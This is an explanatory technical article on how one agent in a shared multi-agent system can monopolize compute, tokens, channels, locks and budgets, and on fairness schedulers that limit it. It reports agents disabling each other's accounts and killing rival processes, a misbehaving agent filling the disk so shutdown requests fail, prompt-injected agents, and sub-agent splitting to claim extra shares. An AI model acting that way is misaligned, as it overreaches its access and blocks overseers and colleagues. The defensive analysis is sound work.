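# Resource monopolization by a misbehaving agent in shared multi-agent systems

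## What agents share and how one of them can use it up

Resource monopolization happens when one AI agent in a multi-agent system takes so much of a shared resource that the others cannot get what they need. An agent here is a language model that software runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, such as running a command or searching a database, the software carries it out, and the model reads the result and chooses again. Agents that work side by side usually share model servers, message channels, tools and a budget. Their overseers, the people and programs that watch the agents, approve their actions or can stop them, often use the same resources.

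The problem has a long history in computing. *Position* (He, Xing and colleagues, 2026) compares it with denial-of-service attacks, which cut legitimate users off from a service, and with attacks that fill a machine's memory or give an algorithm the inputs it processes most slowly. With agents, the money for metered services can also run out. Driving up a victim's bill, sometimes until the budget is gone and the work stops, is called "denial of wallet".

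### A small example system

Suppose a company sets a team of agents to find and fix bugs in a large program. The team has these parts:

- A manager agent splits the job into tasks, hands them out and puts the results together.
- Four workers, A to D, take one task each.
- One model server runs the language model for all five agents. It measures their use in tokens, the short pieces of text in which providers also bill.
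- One message channel carries tasks, results and questions, as well as any request to stop.
- Two tool servers offer functions that the agents can call. One runs code on a shared machine. The other passes queries to an outside database that accepts a limited number of calls per minute.
- One prepaid account pays for tokens and tool calls.
- One human watches, approves risky actions and can stop the run.

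Software called an orchestration framework starts the agents, passes their messages and runs their tool calls. Worker D is the agent that will misbehave.

Real systems are organized in much the same way. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, the manual for an experimental feature of its coding agent, describes a lead that creates tasks, teammates that claim them from a shared list, and a mailbox for each agent, stored as a file on disk. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a far larger team, in which one lead and 999 helpers shared a database and sent every model request through one gateway. The parts of a system can also belong to different companies. Common standards now connect agents to tools (Anthropic's Model Context Protocol) and to each other (Google's Agent-to-Agent Protocol), and *A Survey of LLM-Driven AI Agent Communication*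 (Kong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) lists denial of service among the risks when agents of different organizations work together.

### Compute: processor time, memory and tokens

The machine that runs the workers' code has a fixed amount of processor time and memory, and memory tends to run out first. *AgentCgroup* (2026) reports measurements of coding agents on 144 tasks. Each agent's software used a steady 185 megabytes or so, and tool calls such as compiling or testing added bursts that raised memory use, in the most extreme case, to 15.4 times the average. Needs varied 20-fold between tasks and 1.8-fold between runs of the same task. Reserving enough memory for that extreme peak would leave more than nine tenths of it idle on average. An operator who reserves less risks running out of memory when several agents' bursts coincide.

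A shared machine can run out of resources even when no agent misbehaves. Martin reports that a single shared machine reached its limits at about 100 agents, and that more than half of the 100-agent runs stopped or restarted because memory, disk or processor time ran out. For the run with 1,000 agents, the team gave each agent its own lightweight virtual machine.

If D starts a huge build on the shared machine, worker A's tests take longer or fail partway through, with no reference to D in the error message. Contention can also affect results less visibly. *TideSand* (2026), a study of the isolated environments in which agents run code, repeated ten tool calls ten times each under three allocations of processor and memory, and also compared the agents' final benchmark scores. Contention raised some scores and lowered others. An agent that times an experiment on a crowded machine can mistake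 the effect of its neighbour's load for a property of its own code, and choose its next step on that basis.

Agents that use the same model server compete for tokens. Providers set rate limits, which cap requests or tokens per unit of time, and a team often shares one limit. If the limit is 100,000 tokens a minute and D uses 90,000, the manager and the other three workers have 10,000 between them, and the server rejects or delays any requests beyond that. In the *AgentCgroup* measurements, the model's reasoning took 40–45% of task time, and tool calls and start-up took the rest, so a shortage on either the model server or the shared machine slows an agent considerably.

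The human sees five agents running and a server at full use, as they would if the agents were all working normally. Only a breakdown of server use by agent would show that D is responsible. If the human relies on a monitoring program that calls the same model server, its warnings also arrive late.

### Communication channels

D can crowd the message channel by sending too much. He et al. describe attacks in which the messages between agents grow longer until the components that process them overload. Because an agent reads a message by feeding it to the model, sending many long messages to the manager also uses up tokens and money.

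D can also exhaust whatever the channel depends on. Mailboxes in Anthropic's agent teams are files, so when the disk is full, sending any message, including a shutdown request, fails with an error. If D fills the disk with log files, the lead may be unable to ask D to shut down. A person at the terminal can instead press a key to stop the selected teammate. Even when a shutdown request arrives, the teammate first finishes its current model request or tool call, which can take a while.

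A worker waiting for an answer can't tell a blocked channel from a busy colleague, because both produce silence. The human, by contrast, can get too many messages. Permission prompts from every teammate appear in the lead's session, and the manual advises users to approve common operations in advance to reduce interruptions. If D raises fifty prompts, A's single prompt competes with them for one person's attention. Advance approval clears the queue, but it also removes a human check.

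### Tools: rate limits, locks, disk and money

The outside database in the example counts the whole team as one customer and accepts a limited number of calls per minute from it. Once D has used them all, the database refuses even A's first query of that minute. He and colleagues also mention worse outcomes, including exhausted quotas, sudden jumps in the bill and outright bans from a service. A ban can outlast the run, and restarting D does not lift it.

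Locks, which give one agent temporary sole use of something such as a file that two agents must not edit at once, cause a different problem. Lin reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that the coding-software company Cursor let agents coordinate through one shared file with a lock on it. Agents held the lock too long or did not release it, and some failed while holding it. Twenty agents spent most of their time waiting and produced only as much as two or three would. The team then removed the lock and made a write fail if the file had changed since the agent last read it, which was more robust.

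A time limit is another remedy. *AnovaX* (2026), a voice assistant that runs up to eight agents at once, uses a lock so that only one of them types at a time. It limits every agent to 60 seconds, and a background process checks twice a second for agents that have exceeded the limit and kills them. This suits short commands, but it would also kill an agent with a legitimate long task, such as compiling for an hour.

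All the other shared resources depend on money. When the prepaid account reaches zero, the manager and all four workers stop, even if four of the five have spent little. To the other agents, the refused requests look much like an outage. The human can see that the account is empty, but can tell which agent emptied it only if the framework recorded each agent's spending.

### Why one stalled agent can stall the rest

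Even without a shortage, a slow request can delay everything behind it in a queue, a problem called head-of-line blocking. Suppose the code server runs one job at a time, and D submits a 300-second job just before A submits a 5-second one. A gets its result after 305 seconds. Its slowdown, the time on the shared system divided by the time it would have needed alone, is 61. If A's job had run first, A's slowdown would have been 1 and D's about 1.02, with the server doing the same total work. Servers that run many jobs at once reduce these delays, but a few long jobs can still occupy every slot.

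Agents also wait for each other. *From Thinker to Society* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent security, gives the standard account of how delays spread. A malicious or hijacked agent sends queries that force a model into its slowest computations, which uses up shared processor memory and makes every answer late. If the slowed agent is a manager, and the framework makes agents wait for a reply before they continue, every agent that depends on the manager also waits and the system's throughput falls to zero. The survey cites earlier work for the slow queries, but the step from a slow manager to a halted system is its own reasoning, with no measurement to support it. A manager that answers late would lower throughput, but throughput would reach zero only if the manager never answered, or answered only after the others had given up.

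The same survey reports that teams with a manager tolerate faulty workers better than flat teams or chains do, because the manager catches the workers' errors before they spread. But if the manager stalls, it can hold up the whole team.

*SyncPlan* (2026), a system for coordinating agents over long tasks, builds a wait graph, with an arrow from each waiting agent to the agent it waits for, and searches it for cycles. Agents in a cycle are deadlocked, because each needs another to move first. In the example, A, B and C may wait for the manager while the manager waits for D. These arrows don't form a cycle, so a search for cycles would miss the problem, but a time limit on the wait would catch it.

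Agents can deadlock even when all of them behave reasonably. In *DPBench* (2026), five agents reached for shared resources at the same time without talking beforehand. They deadlocked in 25% of runs with GPT-5.2 and 90% with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the lowest and highest rates among the five models tested, all of which have since been replaced by newer ones. With three rounds of discussion before the agents committed, the 90% rate fell to zero. Computer scientists have long known that deadlock can also be prevented without discussion, by making every agent acquire resources in the same fixed order. *AnovaX* does this by acquiring its locks in alphabetical order.

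Stuck agents sometimes keep working. *When to Use Subagents* (2026) describes a case in which one agent built a program and another tested it, but the builder had never received a fact about memory layout that the build required. The builder kept adjusting settings unrelated to the problem and the tester kept rebuilding and rerunning the program, so both continued to use the machine and the model.

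### Fault, compromise or a goal pursued at others' expense

D may have taken the database allowance because of an ordinary fault, such as a loop that retries a failed call forever, and Cursor's forgotten locks were also faults. In *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), faults in running and coordinating agents were the largest category of issues that practitioners reported, at 22.0%. That category also includes managers that fail to delegate and chains that stop after one agent, so the figure is only weak evidence of how often a shared resource ran out.

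An attacker may instead have compromised D, for example by planting instructions in a document that D read. Zhang and colleagues list both infinite loops and malicious instructions as ways for an agent to exhaust a cloud system's computing resources. The two could look identical on a usage graph.

Or D may be working properly towards its own goal and treating the others as obstacles. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), researchers had several agents convert the same software project, each into a different programming language. None knew about the others at the start. The agents concluded that someone was impeding them on purpose. They disabled each other's accounts and wrote scripts that repeatedly found and killed competing processes, although no outsider had tampered with the agents. Milder conflict can also do harm. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara,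 Namchittai and colleagues (2026) found that groups did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone.

A cap on D's calls protects A in all three cases, so the cause hardly matters for the next few minutes, but it does matter for what the human does afterwards. Restarting D may clear a fault, but it will not help against a planted instruction if D opens the same document again. An agent that treats its colleagues as obstacles may treat a limit the same way, so the limit has to sit somewhere D cannot change it. To find out which case it is, the human has to read what D read and wrote.

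### Consumption, cost and delay

Researchers measure the damage by what the agent consumed (tokens, memory, tool calls), what that consumption cost, or how long other agents had to wait and how often a server refused them. These measures are not interchangeable, because monopolization concerns the effect on other agents, and only delay and refusal measure that directly. For resource-exhaustion attacks, in which the attacker's goal is excessive operating cost, He and colleagues propose measuring output length, memory use, computation time and the frequency of tool calls. An attack could score high on all of these without disrupting any other agent.

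High consumption often just means that the job is large. Martin's 1,000 agents used about 2 billion output tokens in 28.7 hours on a mathematical proof, about a third of the roughly 6 billion that an earlier, smaller team had needed for the same proof. That total doesn't show whether any agent waited for another.

An agent can also hold up others without consuming anything, as when it fails to release a lock that nineteen other agents are waiting for. The harm may not show up in the cost either. In the minute when D took 90,000 of the 100,000 tokens, the team's bill was the same as if each of the five agents had used 20,000, assuming a single price per token.

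*TenonAgent* (2026), a system for packing many agents onto one machine, shows that peak memory alone can understate the effect of unrestrained memory growth. With 8 gigabytes available, switching off the mechanism that restrains this growth raised peak memory by about 8%, from 7,415 to 7,978 megabytes, but raised median latency by 61%, from 522 to 842 seconds. The machine also ran out of memory three times, which it had not done with the mechanism on.

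## What theory says about guaranteeing each agent a share

Computer scientists first defined denial of service formally in the 1980s, for operating systems that ran many people's programs on one machine. Virgil Gligor proposed a general definition in *A Note on the Denial-of-Service Problem* (1983) and in a journal article a year later. In *A Formal Specification and Verification Method* (1988), Yu and Gligor wrote that one group of authorized users denies service to another by making the service unavailable for longer than its intended and advertised waiting time.

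The word "authorized" matters here because worker D, the misbehaving agent in the example team, is allowed to query the database. If the operator promises answers within two minutes and D's queries hold up worker A for three, D has denied service to A, regardless of D's motive or the queries' cost. The definition assumes that the resources would suffice if the other users were absent, a condition made explicit in the UC Davis lecture course *ECS 235B, Foundations of Computer and Information Security* (2026). It therefore doesn't cover a database that would be too slow even if A were its only user.

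### Waiting-time guarantees and the rules users must keep

A finite-waiting-time policy guarantees that every user who requests a service eventually gets it, so even an hour's wait doesn't prove a violation. A maximum-waiting-time policy sets a limit on the wait. An overseer needs that limit to detect violations, since a program can start a timer at each request and raise an alarm once the limit plus the longest service time has passed.

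Yu and Gligor trace violations to "undesirable" dependencies, in which one user's work depends on the behaviour of another user with whom it shares nothing on purpose. Two workers that edit the same file depend on each other legitimately, but A's dependence on D not overusing the database is undesirable because their tasks are unrelated. The most common sources were missing quotas, quotas that users could get round, and poor handling of users who reached their quota. Some scheduling rules also create undesirable dependencies. Serving the shortest job first would have kept A's 5-second job from waiting behind D's 300-second one, but a steady stream of short jobs can then keep a long one waiting forever.

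An agent can monopolize a service even when the service schedules requests fairly. Suppose a tool server has four slots and grants them strictly in turn. D keeps rejoining the queue and never releases a slot. Once D holds all four, nobody else can run anything, although the server has treated everyone equally. Yu and Gligor (1990), in *A specification and verification method for preventing denial of service*, therefore argued that fair access alone cannot show that a system prevents denial of service. A proof also needs user agreements, which are rules about how users call the service.

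For a lock, the agreement begins by listing the allowed operations (acquire and release) and requiring that at no point has a user released more often than it has acquired. The sequence acquire, release, release, acquire breaks this rule because the user releases twice after acquiring only once. The sequence acquire, release, acquire, acquire, release follows the rule but leaves the user holding a lock at the end, so the agreement must also require that whenever someone is waiting, enough releases eventually follow.

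Under such an agreement, every user's wait is finite if the service has two properties, fairness and simultaneity. Fairness means that a user who keeps getting chances to proceed does not stay blocked forever. Simultaneity means that everything the user needs becomes available at the same moment. Without simultaneity, a worker that needs two free slots and an idle allocator could wait forever, because the slots might be free only while the allocator is busy.

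Code outside the service can enforce the user agreement by checking each call before it reaches the service. In an agent system, the orchestration framework is a natural place for this code because it already runs the tool calls. Cursor's agents broke an unenforced agreement of this kind when they failed to release a shared lock. The fixed order in which *AnovaX* acquires its locks is also a user agreement. No single resource's own rules could contain it because it covers several resources.

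*A resource allocation model for denial of service* (Millen, 1992) models systems that can guarantee a maximum wait. Its core is a "denial-of-service protection base", a monitor that allocates resources and takes them back. A UC Davis course describes this monitor as tamperproof and impossible to prevent from operating. The guarantee covers only benign processes, meaning those that follow the user agreement.

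The course proves the promise for a simple case. A number of processes, *n*, take turns on one processor in slices of length *q*. The agreement requires that each process ask for no more than the system has, and for no longer than a fixed limit *M*; that it run for some minimum time whenever it gets a turn; and that this running time reduce the time for which it still needs its resources. The monitor gives one process everything it needs, lets it run slice after slice until it has finished, takes everything back and moves on. If each turn brings at least *d* of progress, the process finishes within ⌊*M*/*d* + 1⌋ turns, where the brackets mean rounding down. One full cycle through all the processes then takes at most

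$$n\left[t_a + \left\lfloor \tfrac{M}{d} + 1 \right\rfloor (q + t_{CPU}) + t_d\right]$$

where $t_a$, $t_{CPU}$ and $t_d$ are the times needed to hand out the resources, hand over the processor and take the resources back.

With five agents, a limit *M* of 60 seconds, slices and minimum progress of 10 seconds each, and one second for each administrative step, the bound is 395 seconds. Without *M* there would be no bound, and without minimum progress D could take its turns and waste them. The bound also grows with *n*. If D started 90 sub-agents and the monitor treated each as a separate process, the bound would rise to 7,505 seconds, more than two hours, without anyone breaking the agreement.

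These are worst-case bounds, which are necessary when someone may cause the delay on purpose. The course contrasts them with ordinary availability engineering, which assumes average conditions and a statistical model of failures. Millen also suggested probabilistic waiting-time policies, such as serving 99% of requests within a minute. Such a policy would suit agents, whose running times vary, but an attacker could try to force the most important request into the other 1%.

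Enforcing an agreement also requires knowing who the users are. Meadows objected in *A Formal Framework and Evaluation Method for Network Denial of Service* that attackers on a network can tie up a server with the messages meant to establish identity, before any access rule applies. This objection matters more when agents of different organizations contact each other, because agents inside one framework are known from the start.

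### Max-min fairness

A waiting-time limit does not settle how to divide a resource when users want more than there is. The standard answer is max-min fairness, a division in which no one's share can grow without cutting someone whose share is no larger. Demers, Keshav and Shenker (1989), in *Analysis and Simulation of a Fair Queueing Algorithm*, give a definition that also shows how to calculate it. No user receives more than it requests. Among divisions that respect this, the chosen one gives the worst-served user as much as possible. Then set that user and its share aside, and the same must hold for the users and capacity that remain. For a single resource this comes down to one number, the fair share $\mu_{fair}$. A user who requests $\rho_i$ receives

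$$\mu_i = \min(\mu_{fair}, \rho_i)$$

and $\mu_{fair}$ is set at the level where the shares add up to the capacity.

In a simple example, a server completes 10 calls a minute. Nine agents send 1 call a minute each and a tenth sends 100, for a total of 109. If the server divides its capacity in proportion to requests, each ordinary agent gets 10/109, or about 0.09 calls a minute, and the tenth gets about 9.2. Serving calls in order of arrival has roughly this effect, and Demers and colleagues point out that a single source can capture any fraction of the capacity by sending fast enough. Under max-min fairness, each agent's fair share is 1 call a minute, so the ordinary agents get all they requested and the tenth gets 1. The tenth would gain nothing by sending 1,000 calls instead. A rule is called strategy-proof if no user can gain by misstating its needs.

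A fixed partition of one call a minute per agent would protect the nine ordinary agents as well as the max-min rule does, but it wastes capacity. If five of them stop making calls, the partition leaves five calls a minute unused, while the max-min rule raises the tenth agent's share to 6. Bernstein describes the same trade-off for disk space. Separate partitions protect users from each other but stay mostly empty. If an administrator instead promises each user ten times an equal share of the disk, the disk fills up once a tenth of the users use their full allowance.

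Max-min fairness cannot create capacity. A hundred honest agents that each need 1 call a minute would get 0.1 each from this server.

### Counting sub-agents as separate users

The tenth agent can produce the same result alone. Suppose it starts 90 sub-agents, and it and each sub-agent request 1 call a minute. The server now has 100 users with equal requests, 91 of which belong to the tenth agent. Max-min fairness gives each user 0.1 calls a minute.

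| How the server divides its 10 calls a minute | Each ordinary agent gets | Tenth agent and its sub-agents get |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to requests | 0.09 | 9.2 |
| Max-min, ten agents | 1 | 1 |
| Max-min, 100 identities | 0.1 | 9.1 |
| Max-min, sub-agents charged to the agent that started them | 1 | 1 |

An ordinary agent now waits ten minutes per call, only slightly less than the wait of about eleven minutes under the proportional rule. If the operator had promised a wait of at most two minutes, this would be denial of service by Gligor's definition, even though the server treats every identity equally.

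Computer scientists call this trick a Sybil attack, a term that *The Cost of Sybils, Credible Commitments, and False-Name Proof Mechanisms* (2023) traces to John Douceur. The paper notes that auction theorists call it a false-name strategy. An agent can have the same effect on the server without intending an attack if it splits a job among sub-agents, which is a normal way to work.

Fernandez (2026), in *Irreducible Governance Structure for Autonomous Agent Systems*, states the general result. If a rule gives equal shares to *N* agents regardless of who controls them, an actor that controls *m* of them receives *m*/*N* of the total, which is 91% here and approaches 100% as *m* grows. The proofs are short and add little to this arithmetic, but they do establish that no rule that ignores control can guarantee equal shares between actors. A quota for each actor, charged with the combined use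 of all its agents, removes the gain from splitting. It is harder to enforce, since each agent's allowance depends on a running total that it shares with the actor's other agents.

Nag (2025), in *On Sybil Proofness in Competitive Combinatorial Exchanges*, finds a similar pattern in a market where participants trade bundles of goods. Fairness between identities did not ensure fairness between the people or firms behind them, and the gains from splitting into several identities vanished only if each participant's fraction of the identities shrank towards zero as the market grew. Tool servers usually lack the prices and endowments of that market, so the result supports the conclusion only by analogy.

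The server should therefore charge all use to the root agent, the one that started the task, however many sub-agents it has. As a precedent, Oracle (2014) describes a scheduler for its Solaris operating system that lets administrators assign processor shares to a whole project. A budget passed down from a root agent to its sub-agents applies the same principle to total spending.

A drawback of root-level charging is that a root agent with 90 helpers doing useful work gets no more than a root agent working alone. An operator can correct this with weights. If the tenth agent has weight 2 and the others weight 1, the tenth gets about 1.8 calls a minute and the others about 0.9, but someone has to decide that the tenth agent's work deserves the larger share.

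If the manager in the example team started all four workers, their use counts against one root. This protects other teams from this one, but it does not protect A from D. Protecting A requires a second max-min division within the team's share, with D and any sub-agents of D counted as one user.

Demers and colleagues faced the same choice of whom to count as a user on a network. Equal shares per process would encourage people to start more processes. Equal shares per receiver would let a broken or malicious sender use up a victim's incoming share. Equal shares per sender would unduly restrict machines that many others rely on, such as file servers. They chose equal shares for each pair of sender and receiver, but acknowledged that a malicious sender could still take unlimited capacity by sending to many receivers. An agent framework that gave equal shares to each pair of agent and tool would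 have the same weakness, since D could claim another share by calling another tool.

### Fair queueing

A max-min division specifies each agent's rate, but a server also has to decide which request to handle next. John Nagle proposed that network equipment keep a separate queue for each sender and serve the queues in rotation, so that a sender that floods the network only lengthens its own queue. Demers and colleagues objected that this gives a sender of long packets more capacity than a sender of short ones. Agents that share a model server also send requests of different sizes, and one request may need a hundred times as many tokens as another.

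Fair queueing repairs this by imitating an ideal server that rotates through the queues one bit at a time. The scheduler keeps a counter, *R*(*t*), of how many rounds the ideal server would have completed by time *t*. The counter works as a virtual clock that runs more slowly when more users are active, since each round then takes longer. (Virtual Clock is also the name of a separate algorithm by Lixia Zhang.) When a user's *i*-th packet, of size $P_i$, arrives at time $t_i$, the scheduler computes a start number and a finish number:

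$$S_i = \max(F_{i-1}, R(t_i)), \qquad F_i = S_i + P_i$$

Whenever the line becomes free, the packet with the smallest finish number goes next. The maximum in the formula makes a busy user's packets queue behind one another. It also stops a user from building up credit while idle and using it all in a burst.

Suppose the model server handles one request at a time at 100 tokens a second. D submits ten requests of 1,000 tokens each, and one second later A submits one of 200 tokens. D's requests have finish numbers 1,000, 2,000 and so on up to 10,000. The clock is at 100 when A's request arrives, so A's finish number is 300. The server completes D's first request at 10 seconds and A's request at 12 seconds. A therefore waits 11 seconds for work that would take 2 seconds on an idle server, a slowdown of 5.5. If the server handled requests in order of arrival, A would wait 101 seconds, a slowdown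 of about 50.

Most of A's remaining delay comes from the request that was already running. The ideal server would have split its capacity between the two requests from the moment A's arrived and finished A's after 4 seconds. Greenberg and Madras, whose proof Demers and colleagues cite, showed that the amount of data sent for each user at any time differs from the ideal by at most the size of the largest packet. Each user therefore gets its fair share over a long enough period.

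Demers and colleagues also added a parameter that serves newly active users a little sooner without changing long-run shares. This would help a monitoring program that sends occasional short requests. When a queue overflows, the equipment drops a packet from the user with the longest queue but leaves that user's finish numbers unchanged, so a flooding sender's dropped packets still count against its share.

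### Dominant resource fairness

Agents rarely need only one resource. A worker that compiles code needs mostly processor time, while one that loads a large dataset needs mostly memory. Adding up each user's percentages of the different resources and equalizing the totals can leave a user worse off than an even split of the machines. In an example from *Dominant Resource Fairness (DRF)*, by Ghodsi, Zaharia and colleagues, two users share 70 processors and 70 gigabytes of memory. The first user needs 2 processors and 2 gigabytes per task, and the second needs 1 processor and 2 gigabytes. Equalizing the totals gives the first user 43% of both resources, less than it would have with half the machines to itself.

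The remedy, which Ghodsi, Zaharia and colleagues (2011), in *Dominant Resource Fairness*, presented at a conference on networked systems, starts from each user's dominant resource, the one of which the user needs the largest fraction of the total. The scheduler then applies max-min fairness to these fractions, the dominant shares. Parkes, Procaccia and Shah (2015), in *Beyond Dominant Resource Fairness*, work through the standard example of 9 processors and 18 gigabytes:

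- User 1 needs 1 processor and 4 gigabytes per task, which is 1/9 of the processors and 2/9 of the memory. Memory is dominant.
- User 2 needs 3 processors and 1 gigabyte per task, which is 1/3 of the processors and 1/18 of the memory. Processors are dominant.
- If user 1 runs *y* tasks and user 2 runs *z*, equal dominant shares mean 2*y*/9 = *z*/3. The processors allow *y* + 3*z* ≤ 9 and the memory allows 4*y* + *z* ≤ 18.
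- The largest solution is *y* = 3 and *z* = 2. User 1 gets 3 processors and 12 gigabytes, user 2 gets 6 processors and 2 gigabytes, and each has two thirds of its dominant resource.

If each user had received half of everything, user 1 could have run 2.25 tasks and user 2 could have run 1.5. A scheduler can reach the better division without solving equations by always giving the next task to the user with the smallest dominant share.

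Ghodsi and colleagues wanted a strategy-proof rule because they had seen users cheat. One company guaranteed dedicated machines to users who kept them busy, so users ran empty loops to make the machines look busy. Under dominant resource fairness, such a lie hurts the user who tells it. If user 1 claims to need 2 processors per task instead of 1, the rule gives each user half of its dominant resource. User 1 then has 4.5 processors and 9 gigabytes, enough memory for only 2.25 of its real tasks, down from 3.

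The same lie cuts user 2 from 2 tasks to 1.5. Strategy-proofness removes a selfish agent's reason to lie, but a faulty agent can lie without a reason, and a compromised one may want to cause the damage. A has to rely on another property of the rule to limit harm from those agents, the guarantee that an honest user can do at least as much as with an equal split of every resource. In the example, that minimum is exactly 1.5 tasks.

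The proof of strategy-proofness assumes that resources and tasks are divisible and that each user needs resources in fixed proportions, so extra processors without extra memory are worthless to that user. Ghodsi and colleagues allowed for users who do not need every resource, but treated these cases informally. Parkes and colleagues believed that the original argument might be insufficient for such cases, and supplied a proof that covers them and also shows that users cannot gain by lying as a group.

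Guaranteeing shares is harder when tasks can't be divided. An agent that needs 2 processors and 1 gigabyte to start a program can do nothing with half of each. Parkes and colleagues proved that with such tasks, no strategy-proof rule can both be efficient and guarantee every user the equivalent of an equal split. They designed a rule that is efficient and provides the guarantee but is not strategy-proof. That seems the better choice for a shared agent system, since the guarantee also protects against agents that are not acting out of self-interest.

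The assumption of fixed proportions fits agents poorly as well. *AgentCgroup* found that memory use during a coding task could jump to many times its average, so one ratio of processor time to memory does not describe the whole task. A scheduler can measure consumption and update the ratio, but the theorem does not cover needs that change during a task.

Bonald and Roberts (2014), in *Enhanced Cluster Computing Performance*, argue for proportional fairness instead and report that strategy-proofness matters little when jobs arrive and leave at random. That argument is about average conditions, and an agent stuck in a loop or under an attacker's control does not behave like random traffic. However, Parkes and colleagues show that with *m* resources, dominant resource fairness may achieve only about 1/*m* of the greatest possible total benefit, and that every rule with an equal-split guarantee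 or strategy-proofness shares this weakness.

### What the theorems leave out

Fair queueing requires knowing a packet's size when it arrives. The length of a language model's output is unknown until the model stops, and an agent's tool call may take a second or an hour. The scheduler can use an estimate and correct the user's account afterwards, which restores the long-run shares but not the time that others lost. If D's request is estimated at 200 tokens but runs to 20,000, A has already waited behind it for more than three minutes at the speed in the example. A cap on output length sets a known maximum but cuts off some legitimate answers. Even exact token counts would not make scheduling fair across whole tasks, because delays add up over calls that depend on each other. *Towards Fair Resource Sharing in Agentic LLM Serving* (2026) addresses this problem for schedulers built for language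 models.

On a network, the one-packet bound means a short delay because packets are small. For agents, the largest "packet" may be a 300-second build. Unless the server can interrupt it, A may wait up to 300 seconds however fair the scheduler is, so a queue that divides time fairly over a whole day can still miss a two-minute promise. Model servers and operating systems can often pause work and resume it later, but many tool calls do not allow this, and stopping a payment or a database update halfway may do more harm than the delay. Millen's model has the same limit, because the monitor may take the processor away from a process but no other resource that the process still needs. Its bound then depends entirely on the maximum holding time in the user agreement. For agents, this means a time limit that something outside the agent enforces.

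All of these results also take the list of users as given. Fernandez's quota removes the gain from extra agents only if the system knows which actor controls each one. An orchestration framework can record which agent started which, but D may be able to open a new account with the tool provider or start a program that the framework does not track. As a first defence, Nag suggests making new identities hard to create. That would not help if D asked worker B to run D's queries, because B is a real agent with its own share. The calls would count against B unless the framework also recorded who B made them for.

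## Measurements of schedulers on shared model servers

Researchers have adapted fair queueing to the servers that run language models and measured how well it protects one user from another. Their schedulers differ mainly in whether they track tokens, memory or delay. Measuring usage is harder than on a network because an agent's conversation can occupy the server's memory even while the agent is doing something else.

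### How a model server handles an agent's call

When worker A calls the model, the orchestration framework sends A's whole conversation so far to the server. *Towards Fair Resource Sharing in Agentic LLM Serving* describes how a router first sends the request to one of several machines. Scheduling software on that machine, called the runtime, then queues the request until the graphics processors (GPUs) have room. Widely used runtimes process queued requests in order of arrival.

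In the prefill phase, the model processes all the input tokens in parallel and produces the first output token. In the decode phase, it produces one more token per step. Decoding a single request leaves most of a GPU idle, so the runtime decodes many requests together in a batch. With continuous batching, a finished request leaves the batch between steps and a waiting one takes its place.

The server keeps intermediate results for every token in GPU memory, in the key-value (KV) cache, so the model doesn't have to reprocess the whole conversation at each step. The cache grows with every token, and when it is full, new requests wait or the server removes some stored context and later reloads it from slower memory or recomputes it.

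Suppose A's call ends with a request to run a tool. A needs no computation until the tool finishes, but its next request will begin with the same conversation. If the server keeps A's context in memory, A can resume quickly, but no other agent can use that memory until then. In this way, worker D could occupy much of a GPU's memory during an hour-long build without using any tokens.

Agents in the same batch also slow each other down, because all of them advance one token per step and long contexts make each step slower. *Towards Fair Resource Sharing* reports that, with 32 requests in a batch, lengthening each context from 3,840 to 122,880 tokens made a step take 2.7 to 3.8 times as long for two models. For a third model, which compresses its stored context, a step took only 1.1 times as long.

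### The Virtual Token Counter

Serving requests in order of arrival favours the clients that send the most, so many providers limit each client's requests per minute. *Fairness in Serving Large Language Models* (Sheng, Cao and colleagues, 2024) tested such limits by replaying ten minutes of traffic from 27 clients of Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, on one GPU. With service in order of arrival, a few heavy clients drove up everyone's response times. A cap of five requests per minute prevented this but cut the server's output from 777 tokens per second to 340. Raising the cap to 30 restored most of the output but removed most of the protection against heavy clients.

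Their alternative, the Virtual Token Counter (VTC), is now a common baseline for newer schedulers. It keeps one counter per client:

- The counter rises by 1 for each input token when a request starts, and by 2 for each output token as the model produces it. Output tokens count for more because the model has to produce them one at a time.
- When memory becomes free, the server takes the next request from the waiting client with the lowest counter.
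- When a client returns after a pause, its counter rises to at least the lowest counter among the waiting clients. As in fair queueing, nobody can save up credit while idle.

The scheduler doesn't need an answer's length in advance because it counts each token toward the client's usage as the model generates it. It never deliberately leaves capacity idle. On the Chatbot Arena traffic, it processed 779 tokens per second, and response times rose only for clients that exceeded their share.

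VTC also limits how far apart two busy clients can drift. If clients *f* and *g* both have requests waiting throughout some period, the weighted tokens they receive, $W_f$ and $W_g$, satisfy

$$|W_f - W_g| \le 2\max(w_p L_{input},\; w_q M)$$

Here $w_p$ and $w_q$ are the weights for input and output tokens, $L_{input}$ is the longest permitted input, and *M* is the number of tokens that fit in a running batch. With weights of 1 and 2 and the 10,000-token cache used in the main tests, the gap is at most 40,000 units, equivalent to 20,000 output tokens, however long the period lasts. Sheng and colleagues also proved that no scheduler can guarantee a gap smaller than half this limit if it never interrupts a running request and never leaves usable memory idle.

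In one test, a client sent a steady 30 requests a minute, less than half of what the server could handle, while an "ill-behaved" client sent more and more. The steady client's response time hardly changed.

*Token Latency Fairness* (Bali, Ponnapalli and colleagues, 2026) reports a different result from a harsher test, in which eight clients shared one GPU. Seven replayed real chatbot conversations. The eighth sent a request every second and asked for 6,000 output tokens each time, about 20 times the others' average. The table gives the seven ordinary clients' waits at the 99th percentile, which only the slowest 1% exceed. SGLang is a widely used runtime without fairness rules, and DLPM is a scheduler that extends VTC.

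| Scheduler | Wait for first token (seconds) | Wait for complete answer (seconds) | Server's total output (tokens per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain SGLang | 512 | 546 | 1,635 |
| DLPM | 273 | 356 | 1,781 |
| VTC | 171 | 217 | 1,787 |
| Fixed memory partition per client | 0.83 | 64.7 | 930 |
| FairInference, 1-second tolerance | 1.15 | 35.8 | 1,475 |

VTC cut the wait for a first token by two thirds, but nearly three minutes is still a long time. Its guarantee allows even longer waits. If a client has no requests waiting or running, its next request starts within

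$$\frac{2(n-1)\max(w_p L_{input},\; w_q M)}{a}$$

where *n* is the number of clients and *a* is the server's lowest speed in weighted tokens per second. With eight clients, a cache of 320,000 tokens and the average speed that VTC reached in this test, the limit is about 30 minutes. A guarantee that holds against any flood may therefore be too loose for an overseer who needs an answer within a minute.

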